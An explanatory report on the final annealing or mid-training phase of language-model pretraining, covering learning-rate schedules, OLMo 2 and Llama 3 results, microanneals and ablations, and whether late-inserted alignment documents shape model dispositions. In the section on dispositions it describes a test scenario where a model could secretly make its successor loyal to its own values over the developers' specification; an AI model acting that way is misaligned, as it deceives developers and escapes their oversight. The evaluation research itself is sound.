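# How much data placed in the final annealing phase of pretraining shapes a language model's capabilities and dispositions

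## The last phase of pretraining and what it means for a token to count more

Pretraining is the long first stage of training a large language model. Developers train a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of text. Training adjusts the network's weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on. Near the end of the run, many developers lower the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) towards zero, and at the same time replace the broad web text with a smaller mix of better or more specialised documents. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes steeper gains from less data in this phase than in ordinary pretraining.

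Some researchers want to use the last phase of pretraining to shape behaviour as well as skill. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. Adding a small number of these documents near the end of training worked about as well as spreading ten times as many over the whole run. If this result holds up, developers can influence how a model acts with relatively few documents. The case for this approach relies on the idea that late tokens count for more than early ones, which people use in at least three senses.

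### The learning rate and its schedules

A pretraining run consists of many small steps. At each step, the training program draws a batch of text and measures the loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. It then computes the gradient, which shows how to shift each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The learning rate scales the size of the adjustment. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small Tamil-English model trained on 50 billion tokens in 95,368 steps, or about half a million tokens per step, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Large runs often use each document only once, so a document can change the weights at only one point in the run.

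A single fixed rate serves badly. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, explain why with a classical bound for plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)-L(\theta_*)]\;\le\;(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2+\eta\sigma^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\theta_0$ the starting weights, $\theta_*$ the best possible weights, $\mu$ the curvature of the bowl and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the gradient that comes from using only a sample of the data in each batch. The left side is the expected gap to the best loss after $t$ steps. The first term on the right shrinks with every step, and shrinks faster at a higher learning rate. The second term stays the same however many steps are taken, unless the learning rate is lowered or the gradient becomes less noisy. So a run should start with a high learning rate, to get away from its random starting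 weights, and finish with a low one, to average out the noise. No language model has a bowl-shaped loss, so the bound is useful for intuition but does not prove anything about real runs.

Three schedules put the idea into practice, each after a short warmup in which the rate climbs from zero. For years the usual choice was cosine decay. With a warmup of $W$ steps in a run of $T$ steps, the rate at step $t$ is, in the notation of *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) slightly simplified,

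$$\eta_t=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-W)}{T-W}\right)$$

The curve falls gently, then steeply, then gently again, and developers commonly end it at a tenth of the peak, as they did for GPT-3 and Llama 2. Because the formula includes $T$, they have to fix the length of the run in advance. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) raises the practical objection that a longer run would have needed a different curve from the start, and that any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the middle of the run has already gone through part of the decay.

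In tests by Bergsma and colleagues, lowering the learning rate linearly from its peak to zero worked better than lowering it linearly to a tenth of the peak. Their 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero than after 200 tokens per parameter with decay to a tenth, even though the longer run used two and a half times as much text of the same kind.

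The warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, describes the loss as a steep valley with a river along the bottom. At a high rate, the weights bounce between the valley walls while moving quickly downstream, so the loss stays high despite this progress. When the rate drops, they settle towards the river and the loss falls sharply. The schedule appeals to developers because the constant stretch can be any length. The LLM-jp-4 team forked a branch from its main run whenever it wanted a finished model, decayed the learning rate to zero on that branch only, and let the main run continue. It is less clear how long the decay should last. In a small test, *IMU-1* (2026) matched the training loss of a cosine schedule with a decay over 20% of training, but not over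 10% or 30%, whereas in the proxy runs for *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* longer decays kept helping over the range tested.

The loss drops steeply as the learning rate decays at the end of such a run, even if the data stays the same. Developers who change the data at the same time therefore can't easily tell which change lowered the loss.

### Annealing, mid-training and continued pretraining

The annealing phase is the last part of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls to or near zero, often on a changed data mix. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) splits pretraining into stable training and annealing. In the Agaram run, for example, the developers trained at the constant peak rate for 43.5 billion tokens, then lowered the rate linearly to a tenth of the peak over the next 6.5 billion. For this second phase, they dropped the broad web crawls and made 23% of the new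 mix instruction data that the model had not been trained on. They also doubled the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, to 8,192 tokens. Training loss fell as the phase began, but Kumaresan and colleagues point out that because the learning rate, data mix and context length all changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the loss curve how much each contributed.

Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and post-training (the later training that turns the model into an assistant), and its distinguishing feature is a smaller, curated data mix. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a mid-training stage that added higher-quality text and multiple-choice questions, lengthened the context and raised the learning rate again at the start. The literature doesn't clearly separate mid-training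 from annealing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the source of the checkpoint that Tice and colleagues used as their baseline, calls a stage of about the same size and kind "annealing". Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe mid-training as several annealing-style phases, while *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any intermediate phase, whatever the learning rate does. The wider usage is safer because mid-training doesn't always involve annealing. In some of its experiments, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) ran mid-training on mathematical text at a constant learning rate.

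Continued pretraining starts from a model whose pretraining was already finished and annealed. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took models pretrained on one large English collection and trained them on hundreds of billions more tokens of either different English text or German. They raised the learning rate, lowered it again, and mixed in some of the old data, which is known as replay. They used 5% replay for the new English text and 25% for the German. The resulting models matched models trained from scratch on both collections together, using a fraction of the compute.

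This last case differs from the others because a finished checkpoint's learning rate has already decayed. If training resumes at that tiny rate, new text barely changes the weights, but if the developer raises the rate, the weights start to fluctuate again and the model begins to lose what it had learned. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a higher peak rate improved adaptation to the new data, while a lower one reduced forgetting. A team that still has a checkpoint from the constant-rate stretch of a warmup-stable-decay run can avoid raising the rate again by branching from there, but a team working from somebody else's released model usually cannot. So a result from a model's original annealing phase does not automatically carry over to a finished model.

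*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes further training of existing models, including the open Qwen3 family. The developers warmed up the learning rate, held it constant, then picked a checkpoint for its test scores and decayed the rate to zero from there. All three search and recommendation scores reported for this comparison rose during the decay. Additional training steps are unlikely to explain the rise in the search scores, which had tended to get worse late in the constant-rate phase.

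### Base models and dispositions

Pretraining and mid-training produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Developers may add preference optimisation, which trains the model towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

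A capability is something a model can do, such as solve an equation. A disposition is its tendency to choose one kind of action over another, as measured by a stated evaluation. Tice and colleagues measure disposition with 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, a model designing its own successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. A model's misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which it picks the misaligned action. When a base model is told only that it is an AI assistant, the test measures what the model predicts such an assistant would do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as observing the model's conduct in a long task with real tools.

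### Three senses of "counting more"

Take a set $S$ of $n$ tokens, a measure $M$ (a benchmark score, a loss, a misalignment rate) and a position $p$ in training. The per-token influence of $S$ at $p$ is

$$I(S,p)=\frac{M(\text{run with } S \text{ at } p)-M(\text{same run with ordinary tokens instead})}{n}$$

Late tokens count for more when the same $S$ has a larger influence at a late $p$ than at an early one, in runs of equal length on the same learning-rate schedule. Whether this holds can depend on the measure used and on $n$, since a thousand documents rarely have a thousand times the influence of one.

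Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, work with the limiting case of a single data point, which they remove from the exact step at which the model trained on it. For plain gradient descent the resulting change in the final loss on a test example $v$ is approximately

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T,v)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$$

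where $z$ is the removed point, $s$ its step, $\theta_T$ the final weights, $I$ the identity matrix and $H_k$ the curvature of the loss at step $k$. Two parts of this pull against each other. The learning rate $\eta_s$ scales the push that the point gave, and in an annealing phase that rate is small. The product in the middle tracks what later steps did to the push, and late in training few steps remain to wear it down. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether late tokens win. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of a standard text collection, Wang and colleagues estimated high influence very briefly at the start, a long low stretch, and a gradual rise towards the end. A retraining experiment in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), on a toy model, found that the most important moment for an example depended on what one tested the model on afterwards.

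When people say that late tokens count for more, they may mean any of these:

- **Phase gain.** The annealing phase as a whole brings a large improvement for few tokens.
- **Position effect.** The same tokens do more late than early. This is the strict sense, and only a comparison of placements can establish it.
- **Retention.** The finished model has a lower loss on text from late in its training than on similar text from earlier.

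Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measure retention directly in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They run the finished model over its own training batches and plot the loss on each batch against when it appeared in training. Because the batches are all random draws from the same data, a dip in this training re-evaluation curve reflects timing rather than easier text. To test the effect of position, they trained ten 610-million-parameter models, each with the same 5 billion code-rich tokens in a different tenth of a 50-billion-token run. Within a given training set-up, the best place for the tokens was where the curve was lowest, which was not always the end of the run. Across set-ups, the depth of the curve was a weak guide to performance on new text, which is a reason not to equate remembering with learning something useful.

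A phase gain can be large even with no position effect. In a hypothetical run of 1 trillion tokens, mathematical text replaces ordinary web text wherever the developers use it.

| Mathematical text in the run | Final maths score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 10 billion tokens, at the end | 40 |
| 10 billion tokens, early on | 40 |
| 100 billion tokens, spread throughout | 44 |

Suppose the model with the late dose scored 20 when that dose began. The first 990 billion tokens added 20 points and the last 10 billion added another 20, about a hundred times as much per token. That is a large phase gain, but the same dose given early also leads to a score of 40, so its per-token influence is 2 points per billion in either place and the position effect is zero. The first small dose of maths produces most of the improvement wherever it is placed. A developer who compared only the second and fourth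 rows would see five sixths of the benefit for a tenth of the tokens, and might well attribute this to the late placement.

In their main comparison of training stages, Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents throughout training, added 500 million only in mid-training, or added 500 million in continued pretraining afterwards. Base models shifted most when the documents came late. But the models that saw documents throughout had also received 500 million of these tokens in mid-training, so the comparison shows how little the earlier 5 billion added to the later 500 million. It does not show what effect a small number of early tokens would have had alone.

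### The argument for late insertion

Written out, the case for adding alignment documents (pretraining-style texts that describe AI systems behaving well, or the principles they should follow) near the end of training has four premises:

1. Late tokens have outsized effects.
2. Their position is the cause.
3. Dispositions respond as capabilities do.
4. The effect survives later training.

The evidence for the first premise comes largely from capability benchmark gains during the phase, and the invented run shows why those gains leave the second premise open. Data placed late is usually also better data, and the model usually sees it while the learning rate is falling. In Tice and colleagues' mid-training stage, the learning rate had just gone back up, so even there "late" did not simply mean the last steps of a decaying schedule. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed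 Together* reports that, with the amount of curated text fixed, saving it all for the end was the better choice at a constant learning rate but the worse one when the rate decayed throughout the stage.

Part of the practical case for adding documents late doesn't depend on the second premise. Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. If the first batch of documents turns out badly, a team that adds them late can try again from the same pretraining checkpoint without repeating the earlier training. This would be an advantage even if the same documents worked just as well at the start.

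The third premise needs separate evidence. Mathematical text may teach a model a new ability, whereas a base model trained on internet text can already portray both obedient and treacherous AIs, and alignment documents only have to change which one it predicts. That change might take very little data to make and very little to undo.

This bears on the fourth premise, which is hard to reconcile with the first two. If tokens count more simply because they come later, post-training tokens should count the most. In Tice and colleagues' models, supervised fine-tuning alone used about 4 billion tokens, eight times as many as the alignment documents added late in pretraining. For late insertion to have a lasting effect, something besides position must preserve the documents' influence through the training that follows.

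## What Llama 3, OLMo 2 and short annealing runs found

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2's) OLMo 2, two model families whose developers published their training methods. In both cases the largest gains were on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems.

### Two different anneals in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). Meta trained the largest on 15.6 trillion tokens, ending with an annealing phase. During this phase, the team lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and increased the share of data from very high-quality sources. They then averaged checkpoints from this phase to produce the final model.

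The paper gives the length of this phase as 40 million tokens, or about one in every 390,000 training tokens. This is puzzling because Meta had earlier raised the batch size to 16 million tokens. At that size, the phase would last only two and a half steps, hardly enough to lower the learning rate gradually or save several checkpoints. Either the team used much smaller batches at the end or the number is a misprint, perhaps for 40 billion.

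The gains people associate with Llama 3's annealing come from a separate experiment, in which Meta annealed models on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder maths benchmark, then tested them on other problems from the same two benchmarks. The 8B model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, though the paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. These gains can't have come from the final anneal on 40 million tokens, because Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of that data so that the benchmarks would still test the model on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

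For the 405B model, the same experiment brought negligible gains. Meta suggests that the larger model already reasons well and can learn a task from examples in its prompt, so it doesn't need to train on that kind of problem. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A simpler explanation is that the model had little room to improve. That might be true of GSM8K, where it scores 96.8% after post-training, but is harder to believe of MATH, where it scores only 73.8% even after post-training. Differences between model sizes in how the optimizer handles the last batches could also contribute.

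### The OLMo 2 run

OLMo 2 offers better evidence because Ai2 released the data, the code and scores from before and after the annealing phase. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) calls this phase mid-training.

The team trained the 7B model on about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from web pages. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule designed for 5 trillion tokens, but the team stopped it early, when the rate had fallen to about a fifth of its peak. They then lowered the rate linearly to zero while training on 50 billion tokens of a new mix called Dolmino.

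| Source | Share of the 50-billion-token Dolmino mix |
|---|---|
| Web pages that passed two quality filters | 47.2% |
| Mathematics, mostly synthetic | 20.8% |
| FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions | 16.6% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 7.1% |
| Academic papers | 5.9% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 2.5% |

The two mathematical collections in the first-stage mix made up only 0.6% of it, so maths became far more common. Most of the new maths also resembled the test. The largest part, 6.5 billion tokens, was rewritten word problems in the style of GSM8K. Ai2 also included GSM8K's own training problems and copies of them with the numbers changed.

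Ai2 ran the 50-billion-token anneal three times from the same checkpoint, with the data in a different random order each time, then averaged the weights of the resulting models. For the 13B and 32B models, the team averaged the weights from four anneals, three of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. The 1B model had a single anneal of 50 billion tokens.

The scores below are percentages from before and after the annealing phase. DROP tests reading comprehension, Natural Questions tests factual recall, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

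| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| DROP | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| Natural Questions | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 34.6 → 46.7 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| MMLU | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| HellaSwag | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
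| Average of ten benchmarks | 31.9 → 43.7 | 53.0 → 62.9 | 58.9 → 68.3 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

After the phase, the 7B model had a higher average than the 13B model had before it.

Each of the three 7B anneals used 50 billion tokens, or 1.3% of all the tokens its weights had been trained on. The final model depends on all three anneals, which together used 150 billion of 4.05 trillion tokens, or 3.7%. For the 13B model, the four anneals together made up about 11% of its training tokens.

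The 7B model gained 43.4 points on GSM8K in the last phase, or 0.87 points per billion tokens counting one anneal and 0.29 counting all three. The first stage had added 24.1 points over 3.9 trillion tokens, or 0.006 per billion. The last phase therefore raised the GSM8K score 47 to 140 times as much per token as the first stage. On MMLU, it added only 3.9 points, or at most 0.08 per billion.

These ratios describe a phase gain, comparing a phase full of maths problems with a stage that contained hardly any and in which the model also had to learn English. They also depend heavily on the amount of data used. In one of Ai2's smaller tests, an anneal of 576 million tokens, about a third of them maths, raised the 7B model from 28.5 to 63.5 on a sample of GSM8K questions. That is about 61 points per billion tokens, 70 times the rate of the full phase. The first few hundred million tokens of suitable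 maths may have been enough for most of the improvement, with the remaining tens of billions adding relatively little to this score.

How much a model improves in the final phase also depends on the peak learning rate used before it. Walsh and colleagues trained four versions of the 7B model for 300 billion tokens with different peak learning rates, then lowered each rate to zero over 50 billion more. The versions with higher peak rates started the decay with higher training loss but improved more during it, so all four finished with nearly the same loss. A higher peak rate could therefore make the final phase look more effective without producing a better model.

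The results for different model sizes also bear on Meta's negative result. Annealing removed 57% of the 7B model's GSM8K errors, 60% of the 13B model's and 52% of the 32B model's. The gain in points shrank from 43.4 for the 7B model to 22.6 for the 32B model, which might suggest that it would vanish in a much larger model, but the larger models also had fewer errors left to correct. The comparison isn't clean because the larger models had longer anneals, but there is little sign of the benefit fading up to 32B.

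Some of the improvement comes from averaging. Walsh and colleagues compared the average of three anneals with the best single anneal for six mixes. On a suite of multiple-choice tests, the average scored 0.3 to 2.0 points higher for every mix. On the sample of GSM8K questions, it scored up to 4 points higher for four mixes and the same for one, but for the sixth it scored 43.0, compared with 60.5 for the best single anneal. Walsh and colleagues nevertheless describe averaging as consistently equal or better.

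### How a short annealing run judges a dataset

A full anneal takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate dataset, so developers run smaller ones. Each trial includes its own learning-rate decay, because scores measured while the learning rate is still high predict the finished model's performance poorly.

Meta's version started from an 8B model halfway through its pretraining. The team lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mix, then evaluated the model. The new dataset thus supplied 12 billion tokens, though fewer distinct ones if the team repeated a small dataset. Meta found this more efficient than training a series of small models on each candidate dataset and extrapolating from them.

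Ai2 made the runs shorter still and called them microanneals. For OLMo 2, each one went as follows:

1. Choose a source of maths data, or a small group of sources.
2. Add roughly the same amount of ordinary web text.
3. Starting from the pretrained 7B checkpoint, train on this mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero.
4. Compare the result with the checkpoint's scores before the anneal, using 200 GSM8K questions for maths and MMLU to check that general knowledge has not suffered.

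The team's 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than the three anneals that went into the final 7B model. During development, the team looked at only 200 GSM8K questions and kept the other 1,119 for the final evaluation, so that most of the benchmark would remain a fair test.

One pair of microanneals tested the effect of data format. Ai2 started from TinyGSM, a set of 11 million synthetic word problems with answers in Python code. The team kept only answers whose code ran and consisted of simple assignments, and wrote the computed value beside each line. After an anneal on this version, the model's score on the GSM8K sample fell slightly, from 28.5 to 25.0. The team then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite the problems and solutions in ordinary language. An anneal on the rewritten version raised the score to 65.5, and using two copies of the data raised it to 70.0.

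Walsh and colleagues note that only 2% of OLMo 2's pretraining text was code, which may be why the first version helped so little. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the anneal on rewritten data used 6.4 billion tokens and the other used 3.2 billion, and Qwen may have added explanation as well as changing the format. But a 40-point difference is too large to attribute to chance on a 200-question test, where the standard error of a score is about 3 points.

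Other differences in these microanneals are less clear. The score was 63.5 when maths made up a third of the mixture and 61.0 when it made up about a tenth. Repeating the maths data twice gave 66.0, and repeating it four times gave 65.0. The results support Ai2's view that even a small proportion of maths is useful, but 200 questions are too few to establish which of these mixtures is best.

The OLMo 2 design also can't separate the effect of the new dataset from that of the additional web text or the falling learning rate. For its next models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 added a control. In the standard design, one run uses 5 billion tokens of the target dataset and 5 billion of web text, and the other uses 10 billion tokens of web text. Both start from the same checkpoint and have the same schedule. The difference between them gives an estimate of per-token influence at the end of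 training:

$$\hat I_{\text{late}}=\frac{M(\text{5B target + 5B web})-M(\text{10B web})}{5\text{B}}$$

For example, Ai2 used this design to test multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions. The MMLU score was 58.8 with these questions and 55.6 with web text alone, so the new data added about 0.64 points per billion tokens. The GSM8K score fell slightly, from 22.4 to 21.2. To measure a position effect, Ai2 would have needed a matching pair of runs early in training.

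In practice the team did not always use the control. *Olmo 3* reports its maths microanneals as improvements over the checkpoint before the anneal, so these figures still include the effect of everything else in the run:

| Maths dataset | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2's maths data | +10.4 | +38.2 |
| CraneMath (maths web pages rewritten by a language model) | +18.5 | +27.4 |
| TinyMATH (new problems modelled on MATH's training set) | +13.2 | +13.9 |
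| MegaMatt (another set of rewritten web pages) | +8.0 | +13.0 |

The best dataset for GSM8K was not the best for MATH, so a short annealing run can rank datasets only for a particular purpose. Ai2 tested 25 maths sources in 80 such runs, called microanneals, and kept five.

Ai2 then put promising datasets through what it calls integration tests, full anneals on complete 100-billion-token mixes, and fine-tuned the resulting models on instructions to check that the gains carried over. From the first of five rounds to the last, the base models' average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after fine-tuning rose from 35.2 to 37.3. The last mix did better even though Ai2 had by then removed text that overlapped with the benchmarks.

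Full anneals also show what a mix costs. Ai2 tried two deliberately lopsided mixes, one without maths, code or reasoning examples and one without question-answering or instruction data, and compared them with the final mix:

| Mix | Maths | Code | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maths, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| No question-answering or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
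| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 | 77.4 |

The mix that was strongest in maths and code scored about 7 to 8 points below the final mix on the other two measures. Because the annealing phase is so short, including more data for one skill leaves less room for data on others.

### The same mix on other models

*An Examination of OLMo2-Based Mid-Training for LLM-jp Models* (Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama, 2025) applied Ai2's Dolmino mix to two models from LLM-jp, a project that builds open models with strong Japanese. LLM-jp had pretrained both on 19.5 trillion tokens of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. After averaging the weights from several runs, the 7.7B model rose from 14.86% to 59.06% on GSM8K and the 1.3B model from 1.17% to 30.17%. The 7.7B model's best single run reached 53.53%.

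A single run on the smallest version of the mix, about 56 billion tokens by LLM-jp's tokenizer, brought LLM-jp's 7.7B model to 51.25%, a gain of 0.65 points per billion tokens. That is a little less than OLMo 2's gain from one anneal, and it is good evidence that the gain does not depend on some peculiarity of OLMo 2. But the ratio between phases is a poor measure of the value of late tokens themselves. LLM-jp's pretraining had produced less than 15 points from five times as many tokens as OLMo 2's, so its late phase looks about 850 times as productive per token as the earlier one, compared with 140 times for OLMo 2. The late data was almost the same, and most of the difference comes from how little LLM-jp's earlier training had done for English word problems.

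Eguchi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the amount of data. They either lowered the rate to zero during the phase or held it at the value it had reached at the end of pretraining. The 7.7B model's GSM8K scores were:

| Learning rate | About 50 billion tokens | About 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered to zero | 46.85 | 34.04 |
| Held constant | 51.25 | 17.74 |

With the smaller amount of data, the constant rate did better on 10 of the 12 benchmarks, so the maths gain did not require a falling learning rate. Surprisingly, using six times as much data made the GSM8K score much worse, and with a constant rate it removed nearly all the improvement. The larger mix contained more maths tokens, but they made up 13.5% of it instead of 20.5%, which seems too small a change to explain a fall of more than 30 points. Scores on the other benchmarks barely changed, and the 1.3B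 model did best with the largest mix.

Reuse of Ai2's later data is less informative about the size of the gain, but it supports averaging models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training a 16-billion-parameter model separately on three variants of the Olmo 3 mix, each of 100 to 104 billion tokens. The average of the three resulting models outperformed each of them.

### Why the gains cluster in mathematics

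In the 7B OLMo 2 model, GSM8K and DROP account for nearly two thirds of the rise in the ten-benchmark average. Five of the other eight benchmarks rose by less than 4 points. The data is one reason, since Ai2 saw that the model was weak at maths and designed a fifth of the mix to fix this. A second anneal, which lowered the learning rate on the old pretraining mix without new data, supports this explanation. Multiple-choice scores rose from 69.6 to 74.0, but the score on the GSM8K sample fell from 28.5 to 27.0.

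The maths data may make the model better at arithmetic and reasoning, or it may mainly teach the model to write out solutions in the form the test expects. Several results fit the second possibility. The same word problems helped a great deal when written as prose and not at all when written as code. The model scored 46.0 on the GSM8K sample after training on a mix with instruction data and no dedicated maths source, compared with 28.5 for a similar mix without instruction data, although the two mixes also differed in other ways. A gain of 35 points took only 600 million tokens, which is fast for learning a new ability but less so for learning a new way of answering.

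An experiment in *Olmo 3* shows how much format alone can change a score. Ai2 annealed models on example conversations, with and without the special markers that chat systems place at the start and end of each turn. The models trained with the markers produced them in their output, and their GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary words in place of the markers, the score was 46.02.

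The late phase probably improves the model's maths as well as teaching it how to present an answer, and GSM8K scores don't separate the two effects. Walsh and colleagues found that the bare calculations in Ai2's synthetic data greatly reduced arithmetic errors within longer solutions. MATH scores also rose in the Olmo 3 microanneals, though some of that data came from MATH's own training problems.

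Leaked test questions are another possible source of late gains. Ai2 searched the Olmo 3 mid-training data for benchmark text and found a lot of it, including complete validation or test sets. The team then compared a full anneal on the original data with one on the cleaned data. DROP scores were noticeably lower after cleaning, which had removed over 60,000 DROP training examples from FLAN and similar sources. Olmo 3 used the same portion of FLAN as OLMo 2, so some of OLMo 2's 20-point gain on DROP may come from familiarity with the benchmark. GSM8K scores, however, were higher after cleaning, even though the original data contained a complete copy of the benchmark. *Olmo 3* repeats an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, who had seen the same result and attributed it to the leaked copies being in a different format from the test.

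### Whether a ranking from short runs holds in full runs

Developers choose data for full-length anneals partly based on short ones, so both need to rank the candidate datasets in the same order. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tests a related shortcut, training small models on each candidate to choose data for a large model. Across more than 20,000 runs, the rankings from small models trained at standard learning rates agreed only moderately with those from large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75 (1 would mean the same order). Agreement improved when the small models were trained at very low learning rates.

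A microanneal uses a model of the same size as the final run, and often nearly the same weights, so it avoids the main difficulty, which is that results from a small model may not hold for a larger one. Meta judged datasets with an 8B model, while its flagship model had 405B parameters. Meta's experiment with GSM8K and MATH shows that data can help the 8B model a great deal and the 405B model hardly at all. A ranking from the smaller model might still have been useful for general web text, but there is reason to doubt it for specialised maths data.

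A short run can also mislead because a dataset's benefit can change with the length of the run. Ai2 tested two sets of rewritten Python code, SwallowCode and its own imitation, CraneCode. With 5 billion tokens each, SwallowCode raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by 10.3 points and CraneCode raised it by only 5.0. With 12.5 billion tokens, CraneCode's gain was 13.5 points. A team that had stopped after the first test might have dropped CraneCode when it just needed a longer run. In the LLM-jp experiments, a short run would have led a team to overestimate the data, because the mix that worked well for 50 billion tokens was much less useful for maths at 300 billion.

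Rankings don't always carry over between stages of training either. Ai2 had found the proportions of web topics that worked best for pretraining, with more science and software and less of many other topics. In mid-training, these proportions did no better than the natural ones, so the team went back to the natural mix.

A direct test would run several datasets through both a microanneal and a full anneal, with the rest of the mix unchanged, and compare the two rankings. Ai2's integration tests are a partial test because they are full-length runs, but each round changed several datasets at once, so a better overall result doesn't confirm the ranking of the individual datasets. Until someone runs the direct test, it seems sensible to trust short runs when the difference is very large, as it was between the code and prose versions of TinyGSM, and to repeat the comparison at full length when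 the difference is only a few points.

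## Separating the falling learning rate, the better data and the late position

Comparing a model's scores before and after the annealing phase measures the combined effect of everything that changed in between, which usually includes the learning rate and the data mix, and often the context length. All three changed at once in the Agaram run, and the validation loss is no better than the training loss for separating their effects. Kumaresan and colleagues measured a validation loss of 2.441 at the end of the constant-rate stage and 1.903 at the end of the decay, but they used different held-out texts for the two measurements.

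Scores can also jump when neither the learning rate nor the data has changed. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter Chinese and English model from the video platform Bilibili. For the first trillion tokens, the model scored about 26 on MMLU and 27 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, barely better than guessing among four options. Over the next 200 billion tokens, with the same learning rate and data mix, the scores rose to about 33 and 36. The team can't explain the rise. If they had started annealing at that point, they would probably have credited the anneal.

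A better method is to start several runs from one checkpoint and change one factor at a time.

### Four versions of Trillion 7B

*Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes the most direct attempt to divide the gain between its causes. Trillion Labs, which develops models with strong Korean, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens at a high learning rate. The team then compared this baseline with three versions annealed on 20 billion more tokens:

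1. The first kept the old data mix and only lowered the learning rate.
2. The second also used more strictly filtered text. In the full training run, the ordinary filter kept the best 80% of English documents and the best 50% of others, while the annealing filter kept only the best 20% and 10%.
3. The third also contained a larger share of multilingual text, maths and code.

The scores below are percentages on Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in many languages.

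| Version | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 53.00 | 44.00 | 42.25 | 42.75 | 45.5 |
| Falling rate, old mix | 56.75 | 44.50 | 43.50 | 48.75 | 48.4 |
| Falling rate, filtered text | 61.00 | 45.50 | 46.75 | 49.77 | 50.8 |
| Falling rate, filtered and rebalanced text | 63.25 | 48.75 | 50.00 | 50.50 | 53.1 |

The average rose by 7.6 points. The falling learning rate added 2.9 points, and filtering and rebalancing added about 2.4 each, so the data changes account for roughly three fifths of the gain. The report doesn't specify whether the baseline also received the extra 20 billion tokens, but these would have lengthened its training by only about 1%.

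The split looks very different from one language to another. The falling rate accounts for 6 of the 7.75 points gained in Chinese but only half a point of the 4.75 gained in Korean. Much of this difference could be noise. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.25, which suggests a test of 400 questions per language, and a score on that many questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

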